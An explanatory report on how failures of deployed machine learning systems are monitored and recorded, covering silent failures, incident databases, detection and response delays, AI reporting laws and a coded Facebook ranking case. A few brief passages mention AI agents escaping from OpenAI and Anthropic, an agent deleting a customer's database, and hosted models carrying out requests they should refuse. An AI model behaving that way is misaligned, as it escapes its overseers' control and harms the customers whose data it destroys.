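# What incident records from deployed machine learning systems reveal about failure oversight

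## How machine learning systems are run, monitored and written up when they fail

A machine learning model is a function that software fits to past examples to make predictions about new cases. Banks use such models to decide which card payments to block, shops use them to rank products, and chatbots use very large ones that predict text. A machine learning system includes the model, the data sources that feed it, the servers that run it, the application that acts on its output and the staff who look after all of these. Engineers say a system is "in production" once it handles live data and its outputs affect people, other software or business decisions.

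Some failures of machine learning systems in production leave a public record, such as a company's own account, a regulator's order or an entry in a public database of AI incidents. These records are useful for judging oversight, which here means the automated checks, staff review, complaint channels and authority to act that let people notice a failing system and stop or correct it. Other evidence on how well oversight works is thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation (most of these were vendors' web pages), 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine reported a test on a live system. Incident records are not a random sample of failures, and each covers only one, but they can show what an operator's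 checks did during a real failure.

### The path of one prediction

A hypothetical bank scores card payments for fraud. It has years of payment records, which show whether the cardholder later disputed each payment. Programs turn these records into features, the measured properties used to make a prediction, such as the amount, the country of the shop, and the number of disputed payments on the card in the past year. Engineers train a model on the features and on whether each payment was disputed, then export the model to a server.

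A customer now pays €80 in a shop. The server assembles the same features for this payment, runs the model and returns a score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's payment software blocks anything above 0.8, so the payment goes through. Some weeks later, the bank knows whether the cardholder has disputed the charge. That outcome is the ground truth, the correct answer against which the bank can check the prediction. The bank also adds it to the records for the next round of training.

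A fault can enter at any point on this path. It can come in with the collected data. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich describes a pipeline (the chain of programs that carries data to a model and the model to its users) that ranked fresh posts on the social network Google Plus and so discarded old ones. Engineers copied it for another part of the site where old posts still mattered, and the copy kept discarding them. A small change in code can also cause a feature to go wrong. Zinkevich gives the example of a feature that has values in 90% of cases and suddenly has them in only 60%.

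Training can produce a bad model whether the data is good or bad. Zinkevich recommends testing each model, just before export, on examples kept out of training. A fault found at that stage requires an email, but one found after the model reaches users may require an urgent call to an engineer.

The live code may compute a feature differently from the training code, so that the same payment produces different numbers in training and in use. Engineers call this training-serving skew. The bank may also take the wrong action on a correct score, for instance if it installs a new model but keeps a blocking threshold that suited the old one. Outcomes can also carry faults back into the training data. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes feedback loops in which regular retraining lets a live model influence its own later behaviour. The bank has such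 a loop, because a payment that the model blocks can never become a dispute, and the next model therefore learns only from the payments that the current one lets through.

In *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk on Google's platform, McGlohon divides the changes that need checking into program code, configuration and data. Engineers choose when to release new code or configuration and can try both in a test environment first. New data arrives all day regardless of releases, so McGlohon also recommends automatic checks for anomalies in the features.

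### Four things an operator can monitor

A monitor is an automated check on a running system that raises an alert when a measured quantity leaves its allowed range. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Microsoft. It marks a service as unhealthy and opens a high-severity incident if the failure rate of its calls exceeds 4% over 60 minutes.

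Microsoft's rule covers infrastructure, meaning whether the system is running and responding. An operator can also monitor the input data, the quality of the outputs, and real-world outcomes. Infrastructure is by far the easiest to monitor, because servers generate the figures continuously and everyone agrees beforehand that requests should be answered quickly.

Input monitoring compares today's features with a reference, often the training data, and raises an alert when values go missing, leave their normal range or shift on average. It is nearly as fast, because it doesn't require knowing the correct predictions, but the alerts are harder to interpret. For example, foreign payments rise every August because people go on holiday, which can trigger an alert even if the bank's model still works well. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* starts from the problem that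 only some shifts in the data make a model worse.

Output quality means whether the predictions are correct or the answers are good. Until the bank has the ground truth, it can only track stand-ins, such as the share of payments the model blocks each day. A jump in that share is a reason to investigate, but Naveed and colleagues point out that a shift in predictions does not by itself show that they have become less accurate. Many questions put to a chatbot have no single right answer, so operators have people or a second language model grade samples of its answers. Using a model is quicker, but it is unclear how far to trust its grades.

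Outcomes are what happens afterwards to people and the business, such as money lost to fraud or honest customers left unable to pay at the till. They can diverge from quality as engineers measure it. Naveed and colleagues describe a recommendation model whose accuracy in offline tests holds steady while users grow less satisfied.

Outcomes also take time to arrive. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022) calls the wait between a prediction and the feedback on it the feedback loop length. It may be seconds for an advertisement, until someone clicks, but it is weeks for a card payment and can be years for a mortgage. Some outcomes never become known, in some cases because of what the system itself did. For example, nobody will find out which of the payments the bank blocked were honest.

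Practitioners regularly complain that they lack high-quality ground truth. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on workshops that NIST, the US standards institute, held with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said this lack made it hard to measure whether a system still works as intended. The NIST report treats that question separately from whether the infrastructure provides consistent service, and an operator can know that the service is consistent without knowing much about whether the system still works as intended.

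Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the planning and tool use of AI agents (systems that act through software tools over many steps), the servers, and the surrounding application and business. None of their 94 sources covers monitoring for all five layers, and eight cover four. Some operators may monitor more than the published schemes do, but a gap in any one operator's coverage would not be surprising.

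### Silent failure

Suppose the bank's scoring server runs out of memory and crashes. Payments time out, the error rate jumps, a monitor alerts an engineer within minutes, and the engineer restarts the server.

Suppose instead that an engineer renames a column in the bank's database. The program that reads the column finds nothing there and writes a zero for every card's past disputes. The server still answers in its usual time and the scores still fall between 0 and 1, so every infrastructure figure looks normal. But cards with a long record of fraud now appear to have no past disputes, and more payments with stolen cards go through. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and returns normal-looking outputs that are wrong or worse than before. A simple monitor that counted zeros in the inputs would have caught it on the first morning.

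Zinkevich reports a real case of the same type from Google Play, Google's app store. A table of data that fed the system had not been updated for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%. Zinkevich considers such problems more common in machine learning than in other software, because the system adjusts to the stale data and its performance decays gradually, without a sudden failure.

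### Incidents, postmortems and delays

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition, and Rao and colleagues link this to some of the confusion over what people should report and to whom. Here, an incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or degraded service in a way its operator did not intend. The renamed column is an incident under this definition. A bank may do harm by setting a strict threshold that it knows will turn away many honest customers, but that would not count as an incident.

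A postmortem is a written account, usually by the operator, of what failed, when, why and what will change. Companies often hold much more information than they publish. Microsoft's internal database, which Chen and colleagues used, contains each incident's description, cause, severity and repair steps, along with the on-call engineers' discussion.

Four moments matter in reading such an account.

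| Moment | Meaning | The renamed column |
|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | Someone or something makes the change that will later cause the failure | Friday 1 May: an engineer renames the column |
| Onset | The failure begins to affect users, markets or third parties | Monday 4 May: the features refresh, and the bank scores its first payments with false zeros |
| Notice | The operator first has a signal that a person or monitor treats as a possible problem | Monday 15 June: an analyst sees that disputes over May's payments are up by a third |
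| Stop | The harmful behaviour ends, by a fix, a rollback to an earlier version or a shutdown | Thursday 18 June: engineers restore the column |

The detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until it is noticed, here 42 days. The response delay is the time from then until the failure is stopped, here three days. The failure did harm throughout these 45 days. Even if the engineers had restored the column within an hour of the analyst's message, fraud would still have run high for six weeks, so this bank should spend its money on faster detection. An operator whose monitors fire at once, but whose staff cannot find anyone with the authority to switch the system off, has a long response delay instead. Chen and colleagues divide the handling of an incident into detection, triage (finding the team responsible), diagnosis and mitigation. The last three stages fall within the response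 delay.

Notice is harder to date than the other moments. In the bank's case, cardholders were probably calling about strange charges by the second week of May. If the complaints desk routinely refunded each cardholder, nobody had yet treated the calls as signs of a possible fault in the system, so notice still falls on 15 June. An operator that ignores its complaints therefore has a longer detection delay, which seems right.

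### Three questions for every case

The first question to ask of an incident record is which failures escaped monitoring, meaning that staff, users, customers, journalists or another organisation noticed them before the operator's monitors detected them. At Microsoft, between June 2020 and February 2024, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the generative services being newer, with nearly half still in development or preview. The generative services also had more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. These figures come from one company in an early period and may well have changed since.

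Who first notices a failure shows which part of the oversight worked. In the talk *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021), the founder of Google's machine learning reliability team, tells an invented story about an online yarn shop. The shop gets no automated alert and learns of the problem from customer support, where people have complained for days about "weird" search results, and from the finance department, where revenue is down. Underwood argues that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents therefore first come to light in public. The example is not a real incident, but Underwood had more than twelve years of experience in the work.

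Oversight can be working even when a person, rather than an automated monitor, discovers the failure. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports, from interviews with engineers, that keeping models running was manual teamwork, with people taking turns on call, although the researchers had expected more automation. A staff member spotting a fault within the hour shows that oversight is working, but a customer spotting it after six weeks does not, so the last question is how long it took to notice the failure and how long it took to stop it.

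The same questions apply to automated systems that contain no learned model, such as trading programs that follow hand-written rules. Those systems are relevant here because much of what breaks in machine learning systems is ordinary software. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They found that most had no particular connection with machine learning and had more to do with distributed systems, which spread work over many computers. McGlohon reports that 30% were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. Even in the yarn shop example, the model turns out to be sound. Warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarn, and the best supplier has run out.

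When a system has no learned model, engineers can read its written rules and say what it should have done, whereas the correct answer for a learned model may be unknown for months. Failures of trading programs and similar systems therefore show little about missing ground truth, but a lot about whether alerts reach someone who can act on them and how fast that person can stop a system that is already doing damage.

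## Choosing incident records: what each source contains and leaves out

To calculate detection and response delays, a reader needs to know when the failure began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped. Few public records give all three dates. Journalists, engineers and regulators' lawyers write these records for different purposes, and most did not set out to document how well the monitoring worked.

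### Databases built from news reports

Several public databases collect AI incidents from the press. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. Each entry has a title, a short description, one date for the event, the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, and links to the articles. It has no field for when the operator noticed the problem or when the harm ended, though the linked articles sometimes include this information.

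The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has broader coverage but less checking. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a news platform supplies clusters of articles and language models sort each cluster into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Software also fills in fields such as the country, industry, type of harm and people affected, but again no field covers noticing or stopping the failure. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so an incident that the press returns to weeks later can be recorded twice.

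Of the eight newest entries on one day in mid-September 2026, three were warnings about future risks and one was about how Iowa would spend a legal settlement. Another merged several escapes by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic into a single event, so readers cannot date any of them from the entry.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by cause, area of risk and severity. Booth (2026) noted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the researchers had not yet fully validated this method.

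Incident counts are rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. By mid-September the OECD's site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards together. Hazards are a large part of such totals, and in spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found that they made up 5,312 of 14,530 entries.

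Totals for past years also change, because editors keep adding older events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 109 entries that the AI Incident Database gained from February to April 2026, including a sinus operation from 2022 and a Croatian deepfake from 2023. Atherton, the lead editor, had been searching news sources in southeastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. The site's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, when the database held roughly 1,460, so the database's contents depend heavily on where one person looks.

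### Why a count is not a failure rate

A rise from 233 to 362 recorded incidents could mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that reporters write about their failures more. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. To separate them, an analyst needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, and nobody publishes one for most AI systems.

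California requires every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to state each year how many miles its cars drove. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports in a month.

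The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.123, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in step and 0 means no linear relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months gave no statistically significant correlation either, so slow reporting did not explain the weak relationship. Someone with only the press-based count would have learned almost nothing about whether collisions were becoming more common. But by reading the individual entries, Abraham and colleagues could identify when the company Cruise started and stopped driving in California, two important changes in exposure.

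Federal crash reports have the same problem, even though the count is complete. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports of crashes with injury or property damage involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Around the same time, the cars were driving far more. Waymo, the largest operator, passed 100 million total miles in July 2025 and 200 million the following February. McGregor (2026), the AI Incident Database's executive director, concluded in the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that the cars were getting safer per mile, even though the number of crashes had nearly doubled.

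Similarly, the OECD says of its own figures that incidents have recently received more press attention, but their share of all AI news has fallen.

### How much of the record is misuse

The AI Incident Database covers intentional harm as well as accidents. When a fraudster uses a deepfake of a famous doctor to sell fake medicine, the image generator has worked as its user intended, so there is no system failure that a monitor should have caught. This report does not count such cases as incidents.

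Atherton sorted the 109 new entries by type. The largest group was scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media, with 22 entries, followed by political misinformation and influence operations with 16, sexual abuse and harassment with 11, and hostile cyber operations with five. These four groups are mostly deliberate misuse and make up about half of the new entries. Only seven entries concerned AI agents and other software tools that went wrong during ordinary work, and another seven concerned physical systems such as buses, robotaxis and clinical devices. Some of the remaining 41 are also relevant to monitoring, such as those about chatbots that gave dangerous advice, but anyone studying monitoring has to discard much of the database.

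In the MIT tracker's classification, the share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents. The falling share does not show that systems fail less often, because the number of failures can rise even as their share falls, and news outlets readily cover deepfakes of celebrities.

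Misuse entries also often lack an identified operator whose oversight could be judged. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a scam video spreads on Facebook, journalists name Meta but rarely find out which tool made the video.

Some cases of misuse bear on oversight. McGregor argues that a company has a security incident if a model it hosts carries out a request the model should refuse. One can then ask how soon the company noticed the abuse and cut off the account. That question seldom applies to the deepfake scams, because anyone can run many of the tools on a private computer.

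### Uncertain dates, boundaries and causes

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, openly discusses what editors cannot establish. Its main example of an uncertain date is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because some families fell into severe debt and many children went into foster care. The response delay is much longer if it is measured to the last family's recovery rather than to the date the authorities switch off the algorithm. This report uses the switch-off date as the stop.

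Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. A car model may brake without reason on many roads, and investigators may report a dozen crashes together without saying how they differed. A translation program may make the same offensive error for thousands of people. When a new case has the same cause, system and type of harm as a known incident, editors record it as a "variant" of that incident. This is sensible for a library of failures, but it makes counts even harder to interpret, because one entry may represent one crash or thousands of bad translations.

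Journalists usually cannot see a model's configuration or logs, and Paeth and colleagues warn that the operator may not have them either. Logs may have recorded too little or been destroyed, so even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. Even with good logs, it can be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the AI system.

To make the entries easier to search and compare, researchers have coded them with taxonomies, which are fixed sets of categories. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, and one of the two prominent taxonomies, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered 214 of them. Its main distinctions are between tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, and harm that nobody can observe directly, and between actual harm and near misses.

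The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which covered 188 incidents, is closer to what a study of monitoring needs. For each incident, annotators record what the system was for, which technique it used and what technical fault probably caused the failure. They mark each judgment as known or potential and save the passage that led them to it. Readers can therefore see which judgments are guesses, but the evidence is still mostly news coverage, and neither scheme focuses on how the operator discovered the failure.

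The MIT tracker's categories come from a catalogue of AI risks, including ones that have not yet occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the poor fit between such categories and records of real events as an unsolved problem. It also raises the question of whether categories can cover every incident without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative. A label like "lack of capability or robustness" could apply to a stale data table, a badly trained model or a wrong threshold, and each would need a different monitor.

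### What operators publish

A company's postmortem is usually the best public source for all three dates. The engineers who write it have the logs, and a good postmortem gives the minute when a change went live, when the first alert or complaint arrived, and when the rollback finished. It may also explain why existing monitors raised no alert, which outsiders can seldom find out.

Postmortems have no standard form, and in most cases the company decides whether to publish one. It is most likely to publish one after a failure that customers have already noticed. It also decides which early signal to treat as the start of its response. Suppose a clerk at the hypothetical bank from the previous section had told a supervisor on 1 June that the calls about strange charges looked like a system fault, and the supervisor had done nothing. Notice would then fall on 1 June. A postmortem could still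 begin with the analyst's discovery on 15 June, and outsiders could not tell from it that the clerk had raised the problem earlier. User forums and press reports from the time are a useful check because they sometimes show complaints from before the company's first date.

Status pages are more regular but contain less detail. Many online services use them to list each component and its current state, with timed updates during an outage, often labelled "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" and "resolved". The first update shows when the company told the public, which may be some time after its staff knew. The last update gives a reasonable date for the stop. Onset is often missing unless the company adds it afterwards. Status pages also mostly cover infrastructure, so every component would have been marked as working during the bank's six weeks of false zeros.

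Companies' internal outage logs avoid some of these problems. Staff open a record whenever a monitor raises an alert or a person reports a fault, so the logs include small failures fixed within minutes. Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's cloud services and Papasian and Underwood's review of a Google pipeline's outages both drew on such records. Researchers can measure what share of failures monitors catch only from these logs, because news databases have almost no entries for failures that monitors caught without public notice.

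Outsiders see only the totals, so they cannot follow one incident from start to finish or check how the researchers classified it. A log also omits any failure that nobody at the company noticed.

### Regulators' orders and court findings

A regulator's order follows an investigation into a suspected breach of the law. Investigators can usually demand internal emails, alerts and testimony. They have reason to establish dates, because the length of a violation may affect the penalty, and whether staff ignored a warning may decide whether the firm was negligent. The orders therefore often record when a failure began, when someone noticed it and when it stopped, along with details that no company would volunteer. Financial regulators' orders against trading firms are especially detailed.

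A regulator's order may appear years after the failure. Agencies only investigate where a law may have been broken, so a chatbot whose answers get worse for a month will probably never lead to an order. Many orders are also settlements, in which the firm accepts a penalty without admitting the findings, and its lawyers may have negotiated the wording.

Court documents need similar care. A judgment may contain facts that a judge or jury found after hearing both sides, but the complaint that opens a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations. News coverage tends to rely on the complaint because it comes first. Several of the chatbot entries in Atherton's roundup rest on such allegations, and the database includes the word "allegedly" in their titles.

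### Which failures never reach the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

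The bank's renamed-column incident would probably fail at the fourth step. The analyst detected the failure, the engineers traced it to the system and the bank recorded it, but the bank had no reason to tell anyone, and each cardholder saw only a strange charge and a refund. If a monitor had counted the zeros on the first morning, there would have been even less to report. The press record therefore leaves out most cases where oversight worked well. It also leaves out the worst oversight failures, which are those that nobody has noticed yet.

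Recorded incidents tend to be sudden, dramatic and easy to blame on AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm is real but spread thinly. No one can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

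Liability discourages firms from cataloguing their own accidents. McGregor observes that companies need such a catalogue to improve their products, but that it can become evidence against them in a product liability case. Security flaws are commercially easier to discuss, and companies already cooperate on them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting in nine US industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer a report.

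Aviation encourages incident reporting partly by separating the collection of reports from regulation. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can protect reporters' identities. AI has no comparable system on that scale, and most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups.

Surveys could reach incidents that firms keep private. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations in a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey reported having had an AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These answers depend on what each organisation had noticed, so a company that doesn't monitor output quality may honestly report no incidents.

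### Reporting duties in December 2026

Mandatory reporting removes a firm's choice about whether to disclose failures above a legal threshold. Few reporting duties exist for AI, and the broadest does not yet apply.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules (Chapter III, sections 1 to 3) now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The date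 for AI built into regulated products is in August 2028.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are in the postponed sections, so in practice the reporting duty seems to start on 2 December 2027. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, written before the law passed, also lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations. Even after that date, the duty would not cover the bank's fraud model, because Annex III exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

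Article 55 separately requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to report incidents to the EU's AI Office, and this duty already applies. Its scope is disputed. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) questioned whether the Act required a report that OpenAI had submitted. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argued that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents might not be. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

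In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so an agent's deletion of a customer's database would normally fall below the threshold.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline | Dates it asks for |
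|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Not yet applicable in practice; Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The article lists no fields |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | In force | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the EU's voluntary code of practice | Start and end of the incident, under the code |
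| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date of the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Date of the incident |

None of these laws expressly requires companies to report how long the failure went unnoticed or who noticed it. The deadlines in Article 73 and SB 53 run from when the company learned of the incident, so an authority needs that date to tell whether a report is late. That date and the incident's start date would together give the detection delay. The EU code comes closest to a full timeline, since reports under it should include the start and end of the incident.

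Outsiders will see little of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that neither state law requires individual reports to be made public. From 2027 California must produce a yearly summary, but it will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. The EU is, however, reducing the number of places where reports end up. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those within very large online platforms and search engines.

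Other jurisdictions have rules that only partly qualify as AI incident reporting. Wei and Heim count China and South Korea among the places that mandate reporting for general-purpose AI, while Mengesha and colleagues find no such mandates outside the EU, California and New York. The Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to report illegal content rather than system failures.

The most useful mandatory records today are for self-driving cars. US rules require a crash report if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash met certain conditions, such as an injury or a deployed airbag. These reports show precisely when a failure began, but they are poor evidence about how failures are detected, because a crash rarely goes unnoticed.

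The best source depends on the question:

| Question | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How long did one failure go unnoticed, and how long did it take to stop? | A detailed company postmortem, checked against complaints from the time | The company chooses what to publish and when its timeline begins |
| What did staff know, and who could have acted? | A regulator's order or a court judgment | Years late; only where a law may have been broken |
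| What share of failures do monitors catch before people do? | Internal outage logs, published in aggregate | No individual timelines; few companies publish |
| When did a service go down and come back? | A status page | Rarely covers wrong or worse outputs |
| Is a type of system becoming more dangerous per use? | Mandatory reports combined with exposure, such as crashes and miles driven | Hardly available outside self-driving cars |
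| Has a similar failure happened before? | AI Incident Database, searched by taxonomy | Much misuse; no dates for notice or stop |
| Which AI harms is the world's press covering? | OECD monitor | Automatic sorting; includes warnings and duplicates |

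## Measuring how long a failure went unnoticed

Most incident accounts are written as stories, so an analyst who wants to compare operators has to code each one, which means turning it into a row of dates and categories. The same account can yield a detection delay of days or years, depending on how the analyst codes it.

### Coding a record

The dates of onset, notice and stop are enough to calculate the detection delay and the response delay. Three more dates help explain these delays. The date the fault was introduced shows how long it was present before it did any harm. The date of diagnosis, when the operator works out the cause, divides the response delay into time spent searching and time spent repairing. The date of public disclosure shows when outsiders could first have learned of the failure.

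The analyst starts from the most first-hand account, including its publisher's later corrections, and records the earliest and latest day that fit each date. "In October" becomes 1 to 31 October. The analyst then marks each date "stated" if the account gives it, "inferred" if the analyst worked it out from other facts, and "unknown" otherwise. At the hypothetical bank, an engineer might have logged that the column was renamed on Friday 1 May. If the analyst knows only this and that the features refresh every Monday, an onset of 4 May is inferred, and the reasoning belongs next to the date. The analyst leaves unknown dates blank because people reading the spreadsheet could mistake a guess for a fact.

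Many records omit most of the details needed to measure how long a failure went unnoticed. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, has one update announcing an investigation and another, posted at 7:55 p.m. on 8 July, announcing a full recovery. The errors had therefore stopped by then, but their cause, when they began, and which person or monitor noticed them are unknown.

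The row should also record who first noticed the failure: a monitor, a member of staff, a user or customer, a journalist, or another organisation. An alert that staff dismiss still counts as notice, so the time lost by dismissing it is part of the response delay. If the account omits who noticed first, the entry is "unknown", because crediting the monitors by default will overstate how well monitoring works.

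Some outages are easy to code. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that hit ChatGPT on 10 April 2024. At about 17:30, complaints rose to an abnormal level on Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. OpenAI changed the incident's status to "investigating" at 17:56 and "identified" at 20:39 on its status page. It had a fix in place by 20:49 and declared the incident over at 20:56.

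If complaints began as soon as the errors did, the detection delay was at most 26 minutes. The response took about three hours, with 2 hours 43 minutes spent finding the cause and ten minutes putting the fix in place. If the record didn't show when the cause was found, a reader might conclude that OpenAI needed a faster way to release fixes.

Failures in the quality of a model's output are usually much harder to date. Underwood based the yarn-shop story on a real outage, and even its timeline is unclear, according to the talk's summary.

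### From delays to harm

The two delays matter because, roughly,

harm = harm per hour × (detection delay + response delay).

Suppose the bank's false zeros let through an extra €20,000 of fraud a day. Over 45 days the bank would lose €900,000, including €840,000 before the analyst noticed the problem. Halving the three-day response would have saved €30,000, while halving the detection delay would have saved €420,000. A two-hour crash costing €50,000 an hour would have caused far more alarm among staff, but the bank would have lost €100,000, a ninth as much.

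The formula assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate. If the rate varies, the analyst has to estimate the harm for each period separately and add up the results. Some harm also happens all at once, so stopping the system quickly doesn't reduce it. Other harm continues after the system stops, as it did for the Dutch families whom the benefits scandal left in debt.

The formula excludes the dormant period before onset because a fault that affects nobody does no harm. The period is still worth recording because a test or code review could have found the fault then, even though a monitor on the live system's outputs could not have.

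### Facebook's News Feed ranking failure

Facebook's News Feed is the ranked list of posts that people see when they open the site. Facebook moves some posts it considers harmful down the feed instead of deleting them, so that fewer people see them. This is called downranking. Facebook downranks posts from accounts that have repeatedly shared misinformation, as judged by outside fact-checkers, and posts that its AI systems flag as possibly breaking the rules.

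Facebook's system for downranking harmful posts failed on and off for months from October 2021. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal company report, the feed gave wider distribution to posts it should have suppressed. Views of posts from repeat misinformation offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the incident and traced it to a software bug.

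| Item | Entry | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault introduced | 2019 | Stated | Internal documents give the year only |
| Onset | October 2021 | Inferred | The documents report no "noticeable" impact before then |
| Notice | October 2021 | Stated | Engineers saw a sudden surge of misinformation |
| Diagnosis | Between October 2021 and 11 March 2022 | Unknown | Engineers could not find the cause at first |
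| Stop | 11 March 2022 | Stated | Engineers fixed the ranking fault |
| Public disclosure | 31 March 2022 | Stated | The Verge published its article |
| First noticed by | Facebook's engineers | Stated | Whether a monitor had alerted them is unknown |

The detection delay was at most 30 days when measured from the onset of the surge, and probably much less, since the engineers seem to have seen the surge as it began. The delay was between 21 and 34 months when measured from the introduction of the bug, and more than two years if the bug dates from before October 2019. The same article could therefore be used to argue that Facebook's monitoring was excellent or that it was hopeless.

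Onset is the right starting point for judging how well a live system is monitored. The two years or so before it show that Facebook's tests and code reviews missed the bug, which is a different weakness. However, the date of onset depends on what counts as "noticeable". If the bug had been letting a few extra posts through since 2019, too few to show up in the totals, the true onset was earlier and the monitoring missed it, possibly for years.

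The response delay depends much less on such choices. It lasted from some day in October to 11 March, which is between 131 and 161 days and slightly shorter than the "six months" in the headline. If the failure began in October, Facebook's engineers knew that something was wrong for at least four-fifths of the time it lasted, so faster detection could have prevented only a small part of the harm.

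These engineers were already looking for the cause and could not find it, whereas warnings sometimes go unheeded because nobody who hears them has the authority to act. The surge subsided after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly, which makes any fault harder to trace. The bug's age may also have made the search harder, because engineers tend to suspect recent changes first, and undoing a recent release would not fix a fault from 2019.

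The harm was also intermittent. Meta reported finding "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", each with a small, temporary rise in its internal figures. If each rise had lasted two weeks, the harm would have lasted 70 days in total, about half of the period between onset and stop.

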